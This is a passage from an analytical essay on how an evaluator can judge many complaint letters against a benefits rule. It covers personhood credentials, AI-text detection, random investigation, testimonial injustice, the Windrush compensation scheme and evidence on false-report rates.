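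Adding up doubtful reports is also less troubling when nobody faces punishment for an unspecified offence. Suppose the evaluator gives each of 400 letters a 0.6 probability of being true. If that probability is right, the evaluator should expect 240 true letters, though this estimate is much less certain if the letters are not independent. It doesn't need to know which letters are true to estimate how many people the rule has harmed. But if a negative verdict would end the career of the official who wrote the rule, he is effectively a defendant and may deserve the protection of having each report judged separately.

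The danger of retaliation depends on how many people could have spoken. If 400 of 8,000 claimants write and the evaluator condemns the rule, the agency has little idea whether any particular claimant was among them. The clerk in the benefits office is easier to identify because few other people could have made the same report. Large numbers don't prevent collective punishment, however. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite research suggesting that Kenyan communities kept quiet about serious corruption in a World Bank programme because they feared losing later projects. Similarly, an agency could silence a whole town by threatening to close its local office if complaints continued, without identifying anyone who had complained.

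Hard garbling transfers better than the other methods because it gives up knowledge of who complained to get a better estimate of how many people did, and an evaluator judging a practice usually needs that estimate more than the identities. The evaluator could take a random sample of the people whose payments stopped and ask them a yes-or-no question, such as whether they had gone a full day without food as a result.

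The case for unprompted inspections also applies here. If an evaluator examines only the rules that people complain about, an agency can escape scrutiny by frightening its claimants into silence. Choosing some rules at random, including those with no complaints, means the agency gains less from silencing people. It also helps protect anyone who does complain, because the agency can no longer treat a review as proof that somebody complained.

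## Checking who is speaking and what happened

Hard garbling works only when the evaluator chooses whom to ask. When people send letters unprompted, the evaluator has to check the letters, and "verifying" a letter can mean answering any of four questions:

| Question | One way to check | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sender a person? | A step that requires a physical presence | Programs that register by themselves | One person sending many letters |
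| Is each sender a different person? | A personhood credential | One person posing as many | Real people who rent out their credentials |
| Did the rule affect the sender? | The list of stopped payments | Campaigners posing as claimants | Gaps and errors in the list |
| Did it happen as described? | Investigating letters drawn at random | Large-scale fabrication | Claims that nobody can confirm or refute |

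The people in the Xinjiang videos would have passed the first three checks. A claimant who truthfully reports going a week without food could fail two of them if she has no passport and the agency recorded her case wrongly.

### Showing that a sender is one person

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as reading distorted letters, to tell people from programs. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Personhood credentials* that these no longer work well because AI systems can solve them. AI systems can also produce a convincing selfie with a driving licence or a moving face on a video call. So they want a check with an offline component, such as appearing in person or holding a passport, which at some point required an in-person appearance.

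Checking that whoever registers is human would stop a program from registering on its own. It wouldn't have stopped the student who filed more than 7.7 million comments in 2017, because he was a person and would have passed every time. The evaluator also has to know that different letters come from different people. Phone numbers and email addresses can't show this because one person can easily collect many of them, and passport copies would reveal the names of claimants who may be afraid of the agency.

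A personhood credential is meant to solve this. Its issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can use it without revealing who she is. There are several ways to build one, and a common design works roughly like this:

1. The issuer, say a passport office, checks that the claimant is a real person who hasn't already had a credential from it. Her phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs the number without seeing it.
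2. When she writes to the evaluator, her phone combines the secret with the name of the inquiry, using a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The result is a pseudonym, say K41.
3. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. It proves that K41 comes from a secret the issuer signed.
4. If she writes a second letter, her phone can only produce K41 again, so the evaluator can see that both came from one person.

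An inquiry into housing would receive a different pseudonym, say T09. Nobody could tell from the credential that K41 and T09 are the same woman, even if both inquiries and the passport office compared their records. Her writing style or internet connection might still identify her. An accusation escrow could use the same method to make sure its two accusers are different people.

Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single body decides who can take part, but this makes the count of people less exact. If the evaluator accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can hold five, and 400 letters might come from only 80 people. Replacing lost credentials also makes the count less exact. Someone who loses her phone needs a new credential, but if the issuer replaces credentials too readily, a person who repeatedly claims to have lost her phone can get a new pseudonym each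 time.

### Rented credentials and missing documents

A credential proves that a person enrolled, but that person may have since given it to someone else. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) documents this on Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019 to give every person one account, one vote and one reward.

Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's users had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes. Douceur had said such a system would need to test everyone at once. The tests kept bots from creating fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, and even unusually quick people could keep up only two or three accounts. Yet by the end of that period, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts. Most of the large operators were what the researchers call puppeteers, who at best paid real people to solve the puzzles and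 hand over the secret keys to their accounts.

Idena had tried to prevent people from selling accounts by locking a fifth of each user's earnings in the account. A seller could withdraw that money straight after the sale, which cancelled the account's verified status, so buyers had good reason not to trust sellers. The puppeteers got round this by having the same person come back to solve the puzzles each time. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate how badly it went, although the findings help to justify the design that replaced it.

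Idena paid its users between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work. An evaluator wouldn't pay people, but an organiser could. At $14 each, 400 rented credentials would cost $5,600, about 29 times the $196 that 400 names would cost at the 2017 price. That is still trivial for a company with a million pounds at stake. The more useful protection may be that 400 people would now know about the scheme, and any of them could report it.

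Requiring credentials also excludes people. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, and a claimant who has just been evicted may have lost hers. They also warn that paperwork stops many eligible people from receiving benefits, so a check that reduces fraud may also exclude people the programme is meant to help.

Suppose an evaluator receives 400 letters, of which 360 are genuine and 40 are invented, and that 70% of the genuine letters and 10% of the invented ones come with a credential. If the evaluator accepted only letters with credentials, it would reject 36 invented letters but also 108 genuine ones. It would do better to treat a missing credential as weak evidence that a letter is invented. Credentials are missing from 30% of genuine letters and 90% of invented ones, so the likelihood ratio is one third, which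 lowers the probability that a letter is genuine from 90% to 75%. The evaluator can then check those letters in another way.

### Where credentials stand in 2026

Few claimants could produce a personhood credential today. The biggest private scheme, World ID, enrols people by scanning their irises. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the company's own count of 17.9 million sign-ups, up from 6 million in July 2024. About 1.1 million of these were in North America, well under 1% of the population. Even at 1%, only 80 of the example's 8,000 claimants would have a credential.

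Regulators in several countries have objected to how World collects its data. DL News reports that Thai authorities ordered it in November 2025 to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and stop operating there, and that Germany's data protection agency had ordered it to delete iris codes a year earlier. The company has since laid off staff and plans to shrink in most of its markets, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. It now hopes to sell identity checks to businesses, mainly in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

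European governments are building a public alternative, an identity wallet that every EU member state was supposed to offer by 24 December 2026. Three weeks before the deadline, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet it and that the launch would probably come in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). Sweden doesn't expect to release its wallet before 2028.

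A wallet also isn't automatically a personhood credential. Germany's first version will lack pseudonymous logins, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. A study for the country's consumer federation found that services that pool their data could link one person's activity across them. A claimant who uses such a wallet to complain about one government office could reasonably worry that another will find out.

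### Checking that the rule affected the sender

Town planners face a mild version of this problem when they consult the public online. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planning researcher Nader Afzalan suggests asking people for their ZIP code or about their stake in the issue, such as whether someone commenting on bike lanes cycles regularly. These questions are quick to answer and deter few people. They screen out careless or irrelevant comments, but someone organising a campaign can easily look up a local ZIP code.

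The agency's list of stopped payments is much harder to fake from outside. But if the evaluator sends the agency 400 names and asks which are on the list, it reveals who complained. The evaluator should ask for the whole list and match the names itself.

The evaluator could avoid names by printing 8,000 random codes, sealing each in an identical envelope and having the agency address and post one to everyone whose payment stopped. Claimants would put their codes on their letters. The evaluator could check that a code was valid without learning whose it was, and the agency wouldn't know which code each person had received. This depends on the agency not opening the envelopes or keeping some back, so the evaluator could telephone a random sample of claimants to ask whether theirs arrived sealed. The evaluator would need another way to reach people who no longer live at the address on file,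 including those who lost their homes.

None of this helps if the list is wrong. An agency that recorded some stopped payments as "claim withdrawn by customer", deliberately or by mistake, would make real victims look like impostors. So when a name is missing from the list, an evaluator should ask for evidence that the agency doesn't control, such as a bank statement showing that the payments stopped, instead of rejecting the letter.

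An independent list can also help show how many cases the agency's list is missing. Suppose an advice centre has bank statements proving that 100 people's payments stopped, and only 80 of those people are on the agency's list of 8,000. If the centre's clients are as likely as anyone else affected to be on the agency's list, that list covers about 80% of cases, and the true number of stopped payments is about 8,000 / 0.8 = 10,000. Statisticians estimate wildlife populations the same way, from animals they catch twice. But the centre's clients may not be typical. If advisers help them get their records corrected, the agency's list would look more complete than it is.

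Even a perfect list would establish only that a payment stopped. Everyone on it could still invent what happened next.

### Why spotting AI-written text does not spot fabrication

Software that detects AI-written text can't replace this work, because true and invented letters can come from the same chatbot, and deception doesn't require AI-written text. Adler and colleagues give the example of large numbers of AI-run accounts that only repost things real people have written.

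Many honest people probably draft with AI by now. Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), an article from a UK law firm, reports that Legal Ombudsman research published in October 2026 found signs of AI use in 51% of a sample of complaint files. If the same share of the 400 letters were AI-drafted, including all 40 inventions, a perfect AI detector would flag 204 letters, and 164 of them (about 80%) would be genuine. It would miss a forger who paid someone to write by hand.

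Real detectors do make mistakes. Shakespeare Martineau call them unreliable and warn that they may be unfair to multilingual, disabled and neurodivergent people. Some invented error rates show how this could happen. Say the software catches 90% of AI-drafted letters, and wrongly flags 5% of unaided letters by native English speakers and 20% of unaided letters by everyone else. Say also that 30% of native speakers and 60% of non-native speakers draft with AI:

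- native speakers flagged: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 31%
- non-native speakers flagged: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%

Non-native speakers would face suspicion twice as often as native speakers, even if nobody in either group had lied. Most of that gap arises because the software correctly detects who used AI, so a more accurate detector wouldn't remove it.

Bodies that handle complaints have mostly concluded that they should judge complaints on their merits. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI use doesn't matter if they can understand the problem. If they can't, they should phone or write and ask the person to explain it in their own words. The UK's Property Ombudsman won't make people declare whether they used AI, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. In May 2026, the Information Commissioner's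 Office, which oversees freedom of information in the UK, issued guidance to treat information requests fairly and consistently even if people used AI to create them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests*. That advice is easier to follow for information requests than for complaints, because a request doesn't have to be true.

Planning Magazine reports that a California bill, Senate Bill 1159, would instead let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, argues that officials could once tell what people really cared about from the effort they put into commenting, and that AI can reduce this effort to zero. He has a point about volume, but an agency that used this power on every letter with signs of AI would throw out the 164 genuine letters along with the 40 invented ones.

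Complaint handlers already have a better remedy for the invented details that drafting tools can add. Shakespeare Martineau suggests sending complainants a short numbered list of their claims to confirm, and deciding how carefully to check each claim by how much depends on it, not by whether AI seems to have written it. A claimant who hadn't noticed the sentence about her hungry children would have a second chance to remove it. An open question, such as "What did your family eat that week?", would probably work better than a box to tick, since someone who skimmed the letter may skim the list too. The list wouldn't catch a forger, who would confirm everything. These checks also take time, and the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service says incorrect or excessive use of AI can already make its caseworkers spend disproportionate time checking whether submissions are accurate.

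### Investigating letters at random

Somebody has to investigate to find out whether the accounts are true. An evaluator that doesn't have the resources to investigate all 400 letters can choose some at random. Suppose it draws 40. Investigators phone landlords, look at bank statements and talk to the writers. They confirm 30 letters, refute 6 and can't settle the other 4.

If all four unresolved letters are false, 30 of the 40 are genuine, or 75%. If all four are true, it is 34 of 40, or 85%. Those limits describe only the sample. A different 40 letters would have given a somewhat different result, and the usual formula for the standard error of a share shows by how much:

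- at 75%: √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.068, so the 95% margin is about 13 points
- at 85%: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40) ≈ 0.056, so the margin is about 11 points

Together, these figures imply that between 62% and 96% of the whole batch is genuine, or roughly 250 to 380 letters. Having checked a tenth of the batch narrows this range slightly. The range is wide, but the evaluator can now say that at least a couple of hundred claimants probably told the truth, which reading the letters alone could not have established.

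A bigger sample would reduce only part of the uncertainty. Drawing 160 letters instead of 40 would halve the sampling error, but if investigators still couldn't resolve a tenth of the cases, the ten-point gap between the lower and upper limits would remain. Eventually the evaluator gains more from retrying unresolved cases than from adding new ones. In the worst case, the gap can span nearly the whole range, as when the South Coast air-quality agency heard back from only five of the roughly 175 people it contacted.

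The sample can also show where the false letters come from. Suppose ten of the 40 letters came through one campaign group, and all six refuted letters were among those ten. Then at least 60% of the group's sampled letters were false. The evaluator should sample more of the group's letters before deciding anything about them, because ten is a small number and the other four may be true.

The evaluator should make the draw after the deadline for letters, so that an organiser can't prepare a few well-documented cases and steer the investigators toward them. Investigators should also find the landlord's number themselves, because a forger who invents a landlord can supply a friend's number.

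### When lying stops paying

Random investigation can also discourage people from sending false letters. Let G be what a liar gains if the evaluator believes him, and F the penalty if it exposes him. The evaluator investigates each letter with probability p, and investigators detect a lie with probability d once they look. The chance of exposure is then pd. On average, he loses pdF through the penalty and gains (1 − pd)G from the lies that succeed. Lying doesn't pay when

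pdF > (1 − pd)G

which rearranges to

p > G / (d(F + G))

With G = 1, F = 4 and d = 0.8, p has to exceed 1 / (0.8 × 5) = 0.25. The evaluator would have to investigate more than 100 of the 400 letters, and the sample of 40 would be too small. With p = 0.1, the liar expects to lose 0.32 and gain 0.92, so he writes. The threshold moves a lot when the other numbers change:

- If investigators catch only 40% of lies, p has to exceed 0.5.
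- If they catch 80% but the penalty is only as large as the gain, p has to exceed 0.625.
- If there is no penalty, the formula asks for a probability of 1.25, so no amount of investigation is enough.

An organiser who sends many false letters is easier to catch. If investigators have an 8% chance of exposing each letter and he sends 40, they have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.92^40). But the evaluator can't fine a claimant who doesn't exist, so it has to find the organiser or make exposure deter him in some other way.

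When one letter in a batch proves false, investigating more of the batch is better than throwing it all out. Throwing it out would punish the honest people whose letters were mixed in with false ones. It would also give the benefits agency an easy way to defend its rule, by planting one false letter among 400 true ones and waiting for the investigators to find it.

### How the same penalty silences honest people

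The formula applies to an honest claimant too, if she thinks the investigators might not believe her. Let w be her estimate of the chance that an investigation would wrongly find her to be lying. She might have borrowed cash from a neighbour who has since moved away, or have a landlord who won't admit to an illegal eviction. She stays silent when

pwF > (1 − pw)G

This is the liar's condition with w in place of d. If she had as much to gain as he did, she would be harder to deter than he is, because an honest person should expect to fail an investigation less often than a liar. With p = 0.25, F = 4, G = 1 and w = 0.3, she expects to lose 0.30 and gain about 0.93, so she writes.

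But she often has less to gain. A company with a million pounds at stake cares a lot about the verdict, while a claimant whose payment stopped last year may gain only the hope that others will be treated better. Suppose her G is 0.3 and everything else stays the same. She still expects to lose 0.30 but expects to gain only 0.925 × 0.3 ≈ 0.28, so she keeps quiet at the same rate of investigation that leaves the liar just indifferent. If the penalty is a fixed fine, it will also hurt her more than him.

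Her decision depends on her belief about w, which may be too pessimistic. Someone whom officials have disbelieved before might not write, even to an evaluator with excellent investigators.

The evaluator could encourage her to write by penalising proven lies but not unresolved cases, though this would make liars harder to deter. If the change brings her w down to 0.02, her expected loss falls to 0.02 and she writes. But liars will choose stories that nobody can check. If this halves the share of lies that investigators can prove, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the required rate of investigation doubles to 50%. The evaluator would then have to investigate more than 200 of the 400 letters to deter the same liar.

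## How disbelief and demands for proof shut out genuine victims

An evaluator that investigates half its letters to deter liars will probably deter some honest claimants too. Others will write, only to find that the evaluator doesn't believe them or wants a document they can't produce. This is silencing: someone has a true report that bears on the verdict, and it carries less weight than it should because of how the evaluator treats testimony, or how she expects it to. It takes three forms:

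- She tells her story and the evaluator underrates it.
- The evaluator finds her story fairly likely, but its rules demand proof that she can't supply.
- She expects one of these, so she keeps quiet or leaves out part of the story.

(The clerk whose manager threatened to sack her had a different reason for silence. She feared retaliation, and might have kept quiet even if she trusted the evaluator completely.)

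The three forms need different remedies. Suppose 1,000 claimants suffer serious hardship under the missed-appointment rule. Of these, 400 never write because they expect nobody to believe them. Of the 600 who write, 240 lack a bank statement that the evaluator requires, and it wrongly disbelieves 60 of the other 360. It therefore counts 300 cases. Judging honesty perfectly would recover only the 60. Dropping the demand for a bank statement could recover up to 240. Neither change would bring in the 400 unless they heard about it and trusted it, and the evaluator can't tell from the letters it receives that they exist.

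### Disbelief that comes from prejudice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named testimonial injustice in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. A hearer commits it by believing a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. In one of Fricker's examples, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury in Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, because the jurors can't see him as anything but a liar. Warman (2021) explains in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* that the prejudice Fricker has in mind is a widely held, disparaging stereotype that resists counter-evidence because people are emotionally invested in it.

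This definition leaves out many of the ways a claimant can be denied a hearing. A hearer who distrusts everyone equally commits no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, although he may turn away just as many victims. A language model that rates speakers of one dialect less favorably fits the definition awkwardly, because it presumably has no emotional investment in the stereotype.

Fricker mostly set aside people who are believed too much, because she thought this doesn't usually wrong them. José Medina, another philosopher, objects that credibility is comparative. The jurors underrate Robinson partly by overrating the white witnesses against him, so a critic who looked only at how they treated Robinson would miss part of what went wrong. An evaluator may likewise give an institution's account too much credit and reject the account of a claimant who contradicts it, even with no prejudice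 against her.

### Leaving out what the listener won't accept

Robinson at least gets to testify. Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, first published in 2011, also considers people who hold back. In what she calls testimonial smothering, a speaker cuts her testimony down to what her audience has shown it can handle. Dotson thinks this typically happens under three conditions:

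1. The testimony is unsafe and risky. The audience could easily misunderstand it, and the resulting false beliefs could do harm.
2. The audience has shown the speaker that it isn't competent to hear this kind of testimony.
3. That incompetence comes, or seems to come, from a harmful ignorance rooted in the audience's social position.

Her example is domestic violence in African American communities. A woman may keep quiet about it because she expects outsiders to take a story about one violent man as proof of a stereotype about black people.

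A benefits claimant might similarly write that she skipped meals after her payment stopped, but leave out that she borrowed money from a violent former partner. The last official she told asked why she was still in touch with him and whether her children were safe. The evaluator receives a true letter that understates her hardship. If she later trusts an investigator enough to mention the loan, a suspicious reader may take the change in her story as a sign of lying.

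The main objection comes from Warman, who applies Dotson's idea to women who don't tell doctors about abuse and thinks the second condition is too restrictive. A speaker can reasonably expect incompetence from a listener who hasn't yet shown any, for instance because of who the listener is or how people like him usually respond. A claimant whom three offices have disbelieved has reason to expect the same from a fourth. But Dotson included the condition because without it, a listener would be to blame for the silence of someone whose doubts about him were unreasonable. The looser version seems right as long as the speaker's expectation has some basis. It also requires more of an evaluator, which has to give people evidence that it can handle difficult testimony as well as avoid giving offence.

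In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson describe smothering as a kind of paternalism, because the speaker interferes with her listeners' inquiry for their own benefit without consulting them. This description fits a speaker who worries about giving her listeners a false idea much better than one who is protecting herself or her children from what those listeners might do.

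One remedy is to ask claimants directly about abuse. Warman cites research finding that most women experiencing abuse would not bring it up with a doctor, though many would prefer the doctor to ask. If an evaluator asks a sample of claimants whether they borrowed from anyone they were afraid of, it may learn of loans they would never have mentioned in a letter.

### Proving a loss caused by missing papers

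From 2012, the UK government's "hostile environment" policies required people to show that they were in the country lawfully before they could work, rent a home or use public services. Many who had come from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries decades earlier had the right to stay but no papers to prove it. Some lost their jobs or homes, and the government detained or deported others. In April 2019 the Home Office, the department responsible, opened the Windrush Compensation Scheme to pay for these losses, but it required people to document harm they had suffered because they lacked documents.

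According to *The Windrush Compensation Scheme* (2021), a report by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, the scheme's caseworkers decided most kinds of claim on the balance of probabilities, but four kinds needed proof "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. These were actual lost earnings, private medical fees, international student fees and losses from having no bank account. Someone who couldn't prove lost earnings could receive a general award instead, but it paid at most £1,147 a month and at first covered only 12 months. Under that limit, a person out of work for five years could get no more than £13,764.

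Martin Forde, the lawyer who had advised the Home Office on the scheme, gave the MPs an example of why documents were scarce. A man who drove his father to report to immigration officials every two weeks in 2014 had no reason to keep the petrol receipts, because the scheme did not exist yet. Caseworkers also asked for a receipt for a £19.20 biometric card, a payment that the Home Office's own database should have shown. The solicitors Leigh Day spent an average of 45 hours preparing each client's claim.

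Anthony Williams, who had served 13 years in the British army, told the committee that he couldn't register with a medical centre. The receptionist had noticed from his driving licence that he was born in Jamaica and asked for more identification. The Home Office contacted the centre, was told its normal procedure, and refused to pay him for loss of access to healthcare. A normal procedure is some evidence of what staff usually do, but weak evidence of what one receptionist did when she saw the word "Jamaica". The case illustrates Medina's point because officials gave the centre's account more weight than it deserved, whatever they thought of Williams.

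### What changed when the standard did

In October 2020 the Home Office adopted the balance of probabilities for every kind of claim. Caseworkers may not have changed their habits as quickly. The committee reports that experienced caseworkers received no further advice about what evidence would now be enough, and that the department could not give auditors examples of what the change meant in practice. In July 2021 the department told caseworkers that they needed to be only "more than 50% sure", and that they should not keep asking people for documents they said they didn't have. But in Hansard's *Windrush Compensation Scheme Debate* (2022), the MP Stuart McDonald was still asking the minister how he knew the new standard had made a difference.

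The application figures can't show whether the lower standard of proof led more people to claim. New claims fell from around 200 a month to fewer than 50 in the scheme's first year, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026), and didn't rise substantially until after December 2020. The standard of proof had been lowered two months earlier, but in December the Home Office raised the top award for the effect on a person's life from £10,000 to £100,000. The bigger payments may have attracted more people than the easier proof did.

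Distrust also kept people from applying. In a survey of 164 people that the Home Affairs Committee cites, 12% believed that the government had set up its Windrush schemes to send people who were in the UK illegally back to their country of origin. One claimant's mother had not applied because she didn't want to "rock the boat". By the end of September 2021, only 3,022 people had applied, about a fifth of the 15,000 the Home Office had originally expected, and only 864 had received any money. Twenty-three claimants had died without compensation.

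The National Audit Office found that the average time taken on eligible claims fell from around 14 months in 2020 to five months in 2025, although one had taken 1,282 days. By January 2026 the Home Office had received 11,475 claims and concluded 9,224. It had paid about a third of those (3,148) and made nil awards on 5,203, which means it accepted that the person was eligible for the scheme but found it owed them nothing.

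We can't assume that all 5,203 were silenced victims, or that all made false claims. The Home Office says that many of them had sorted out their legal status without losing money, or had suffered things that the scheme doesn't cover, such as racism when they arrived. Around the end of 2022, a social media campaign unconnected with the department also encouraged many ineligible people to apply. But campaigners point to claims that officials turned down and then paid once a solicitor had submitted them. In Hansard's *Windrush Compensation Scheme* (2026), a peer complains of inconsistent decisions even between siblings. The Windrush Commissioner, who oversees the government's response, plans to review a sample of the nil awards, which is probably the only way to find out how many were wrong.

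Officials had counted the opposite error, overpayments, much earlier. By March 2021 the Home Office knew of six, totalling £38,292, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Windrush Compensation Scheme*. The government had paid £14.3 million by then, according to The Independent's *Windrush compensation claims taking five times longer to process*, so the known overpayments were about 0.3% of the total. Other overpayments may have gone unnoticed. Still, an institution that counts its overpayments but not the people it wrongly refuses will tend to think its standard of proof is too low.

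### Plausibility in place of proof

The effect of a standard of proof depends on how strong the claims are. Suppose 100 claims each have an 80% chance of being genuine, another 100 each have a 40% chance, and these probabilities are right. Suppose also that "beyond reasonable doubt" requires at least a 95% chance and "plausible" requires at least 20%.

| Standard | 100 claims at 80% | 100 claims at 40% |
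|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Refuses 80 genuine claims | Refuses 40 genuine claims |
| Balance of probabilities | Accepts 20 false claims | Refuses 40 genuine claims |
| Plausibility | Accepts 20 false claims | Accepts 60 false claims |

A tribunal in Zurich used the most generous of these standards to decide claims to Swiss bank accounts from the Nazi era. Its rules required only that a claim be "plausible in light of all the circumstances", as The Forward's *Tribunal Has Bankrupted the Swiss Bank Settlement* quotes them. The Swiss Banks Holocaust Settlement's *Deposited Assets Class* explains that the tribunal couldn't demand much more because Swiss banks had destroyed the records of 2.7 million of the 6.8 million accounts they held between 1933 and 1945. The tribunal could therefore draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume that any document a bank had destroyed or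 withheld would have helped the claimant.

There is a good reason besides sympathy for a tribunal not to hold missing records against a claimant. If a bank destroyed its records whether or not a family had an account, the absence of a record is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it isn't evidence against the family's claim. Counting it against them would also reward the bank for destroying the records. The same applies when a benefits agency fails to log the calls in which claimants explain why they missed an appointment.

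The tribunal varied the payment according to the evidence. When it could match a claimant to a documented account, the average award was $184,130. When a claim was plausible but no record survived, it paid a flat $5,000, which later rose to $7,250. Swissinfo reports that 12,300 claimants received the flat payment. If 60 of every 100 such claims had been false, the tribunal would have lost $300,000 on them at the original rate, less than the cost of two average documented awards. (The 60 is invented, and the settlement's summary gives no estimate of how many plausible claims were mistaken or dishonest.)

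The part of the settlement that covered bank accounts paid almost $720 million to more than 18,000 people, from more than 104,000 claims. Roughly 17 people were paid for every 100 claims, a lower rate than Windrush's one in three, even though Windrush had a much more demanding standard. But the two figures measure different things. Many families asked the tribunal whether a dead relative had ever had a Swiss account, and often there was no account to find. Acceptance rates are a poor guide to how generous a standard is unless the claims are similar.

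The flat payment also meant that a family whose account had held a fortune got a few thousand dollars because the bank had destroyed the proof. Critics in The Forward pointed out that, at the time, fewer than 2,200 awards made up over 80% of the money.

An AI evaluator could use the same idea by recommending smaller actions when the evidence is weaker. It might recommend restoring a claimant's payment for a month based on a plausible letter alone, but require much more evidence before recommending that the agency suspend the rule for everyone. A real victim could then be paid without waiting for the rule to be suspended, while a forger would gain little from a month's payment.

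### The benefit of the doubt in refugee cases

People who flee persecution have an even harder time producing documents, since they often leave in a hurry and their persecutors don't issue certificates. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, deals with this in its *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status*, first published in 1979. The applicant has the burden of proof, but the examiner shares the duty to find out the facts. If gaps remain after that, the examiner should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, on certain conditions:

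- The applicant has made a genuine effort to support her story.
- The examiner has obtained and checked all the available evidence.
- The examiner is satisfied that she is generally credible.
- Her statements are coherent and plausible, and don't contradict generally known facts.

The European Union's 2011 directive on refugee status has similar conditions and adds that she should have applied as early as possible, unless she had a good reason not to.

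The principle only fills gaps in a story that the examiner already finds believable. Its conditions can also exclude the people it is meant to help. In *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories*, Jane Herlihy and colleagues (2002) interviewed Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in the UK twice, weeks or months apart. These people already had permission to stay, so they had little reason to lie, but their two accounts often differed, especially on peripheral details. Among those with severe post-traumatic stress, the number of discrepancies grew with the time between interviews. An examiner who required perfect consistency would have disbelieved some of the most badly affected. Testimonial smothering can also make accounts inconsistent, as when someone leaves out a rape at her first interview and mentions it at the second.

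The strongest argument for giving people the benefit of the doubt is that wrongly rejecting someone can do much more harm than wrongly accepting them. A country that wrongly admits someone has one more resident, while a country that wrongly sends someone back may get her killed. This argument applies well to a decision about one claimant's rent, but poorly to an estimate of how many claimants a rule has harmed. An evaluator that gave all 400 letters the benefit of the doubt and then counted them would overestimate the number of genuine cases if any were false. The evaluator can treat a claimant as though her story were true without recording it as a confirmed case.

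### How often reports are false

How much benefit of the doubt a report deserves depends partly on how common false reports are. Researchers have studied this most closely for sexual assault allegations, and their estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

David Lisak and colleagues (2010), in *False Allegations of Sexual Assault*, examined all 136 sexual assaults reported to a US university's police department over ten years. They called a report false only if a thorough investigation found evidence that no assault took place.

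| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators found evidence that no assault took place | 8 | 5.9% |
| Case did not proceed, for example because the complainant withdrew or evidence was lacking | 61 | 44.9% |
| Too little information to classify | 19 | 14.0% |
| Case led to a referral for prosecution or discipline | 48 | 35.3% |

Someone could say that 6% of the reports were false, or get 65% by counting every report that didn't go forward, depending on whether they wanted a low or high figure. The 65% is wrong as a measure of lying, since a frightened student who stops answering calls from the police hasn't shown that she invented anything. But the 6% is a minimum, because some of the 80 unresolved reports and some of the 48 that went forward may have been false without anyone being able to prove it.

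A police decision to label a report false is also unreliable evidence that the person lied. *A Gap or a Chasm?* (2005), a Home Office study by Liz Kelly, Jo Lovett and Linda Regan, found that police had classified 216 of 2,643 reported rapes as false, or 8%. When the researchers applied the official criteria for that label, the figure fell to about 3%. Eugene Kanin's *False Rape Allegations* (1994) reports that 45 of 109 complainants in one small American city, or 41%, admitted to lying. The police there offered complainants polygraph tests. A real victim who learns that officers want to test her for lying may falsely admit to lying so that she can go home, so Kanin's figure could include genuine victims.

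In *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports*, Claire Ferguson and John Malouff (2016) pooled seven studies and found that about 5% of reports were confirmed to be false. This is reasonable evidence that proven fabrication is uncommon when people report sexual assault to the police. We can't assume the same rate for an online form, because a police report can mean hours of questions, a physical examination and possible prosecution for lying, and these burdens affect liars and honest people alike.

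Suppose the police receive 95 true and 5 false reports in a year. A new online form then makes reporting effortless, and the number of true reports rises to 380. If nobody abuses the form, the 5 false reports make up 1.3% of the total. If one person uses a language model to send in 2,000 invented reports, the false share is 84%. The share can change this much while people's average honesty stays the same, so an evaluator has to estimate the rate for its own channel, for example by investigating a random sample of the reports it receives. It also has to count proven lies, unresolved cases and withdrawn reports separately.

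### When an exposed lie discredits the truth

Fabrications can also silence people who had nothing to do with them. After the Kuwaiti incubator story was discredited, for example, witnesses to real atrocities had reason to worry that listeners would remember it and doubt them. The case historians have studied most thoroughly began in 1914.

German troops invading Belgium and France in August 1914 killed large numbers of civilians. In May 1915 a British committee under Viscount Bryce published a report on these crimes, drawing on about 1,200 witness statements. The witnesses had not testified under oath, the committee withheld their names, and there was little evidence for some of the most lurid stories. In April 1917 British newspapers claimed that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat. The British foreign secretary accepted Germany's denial in 1925. Three years later, the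 politician Arthur Ponsonby's *Falsehood in War-Time* taught many readers to see atrocity stories as a government trick.

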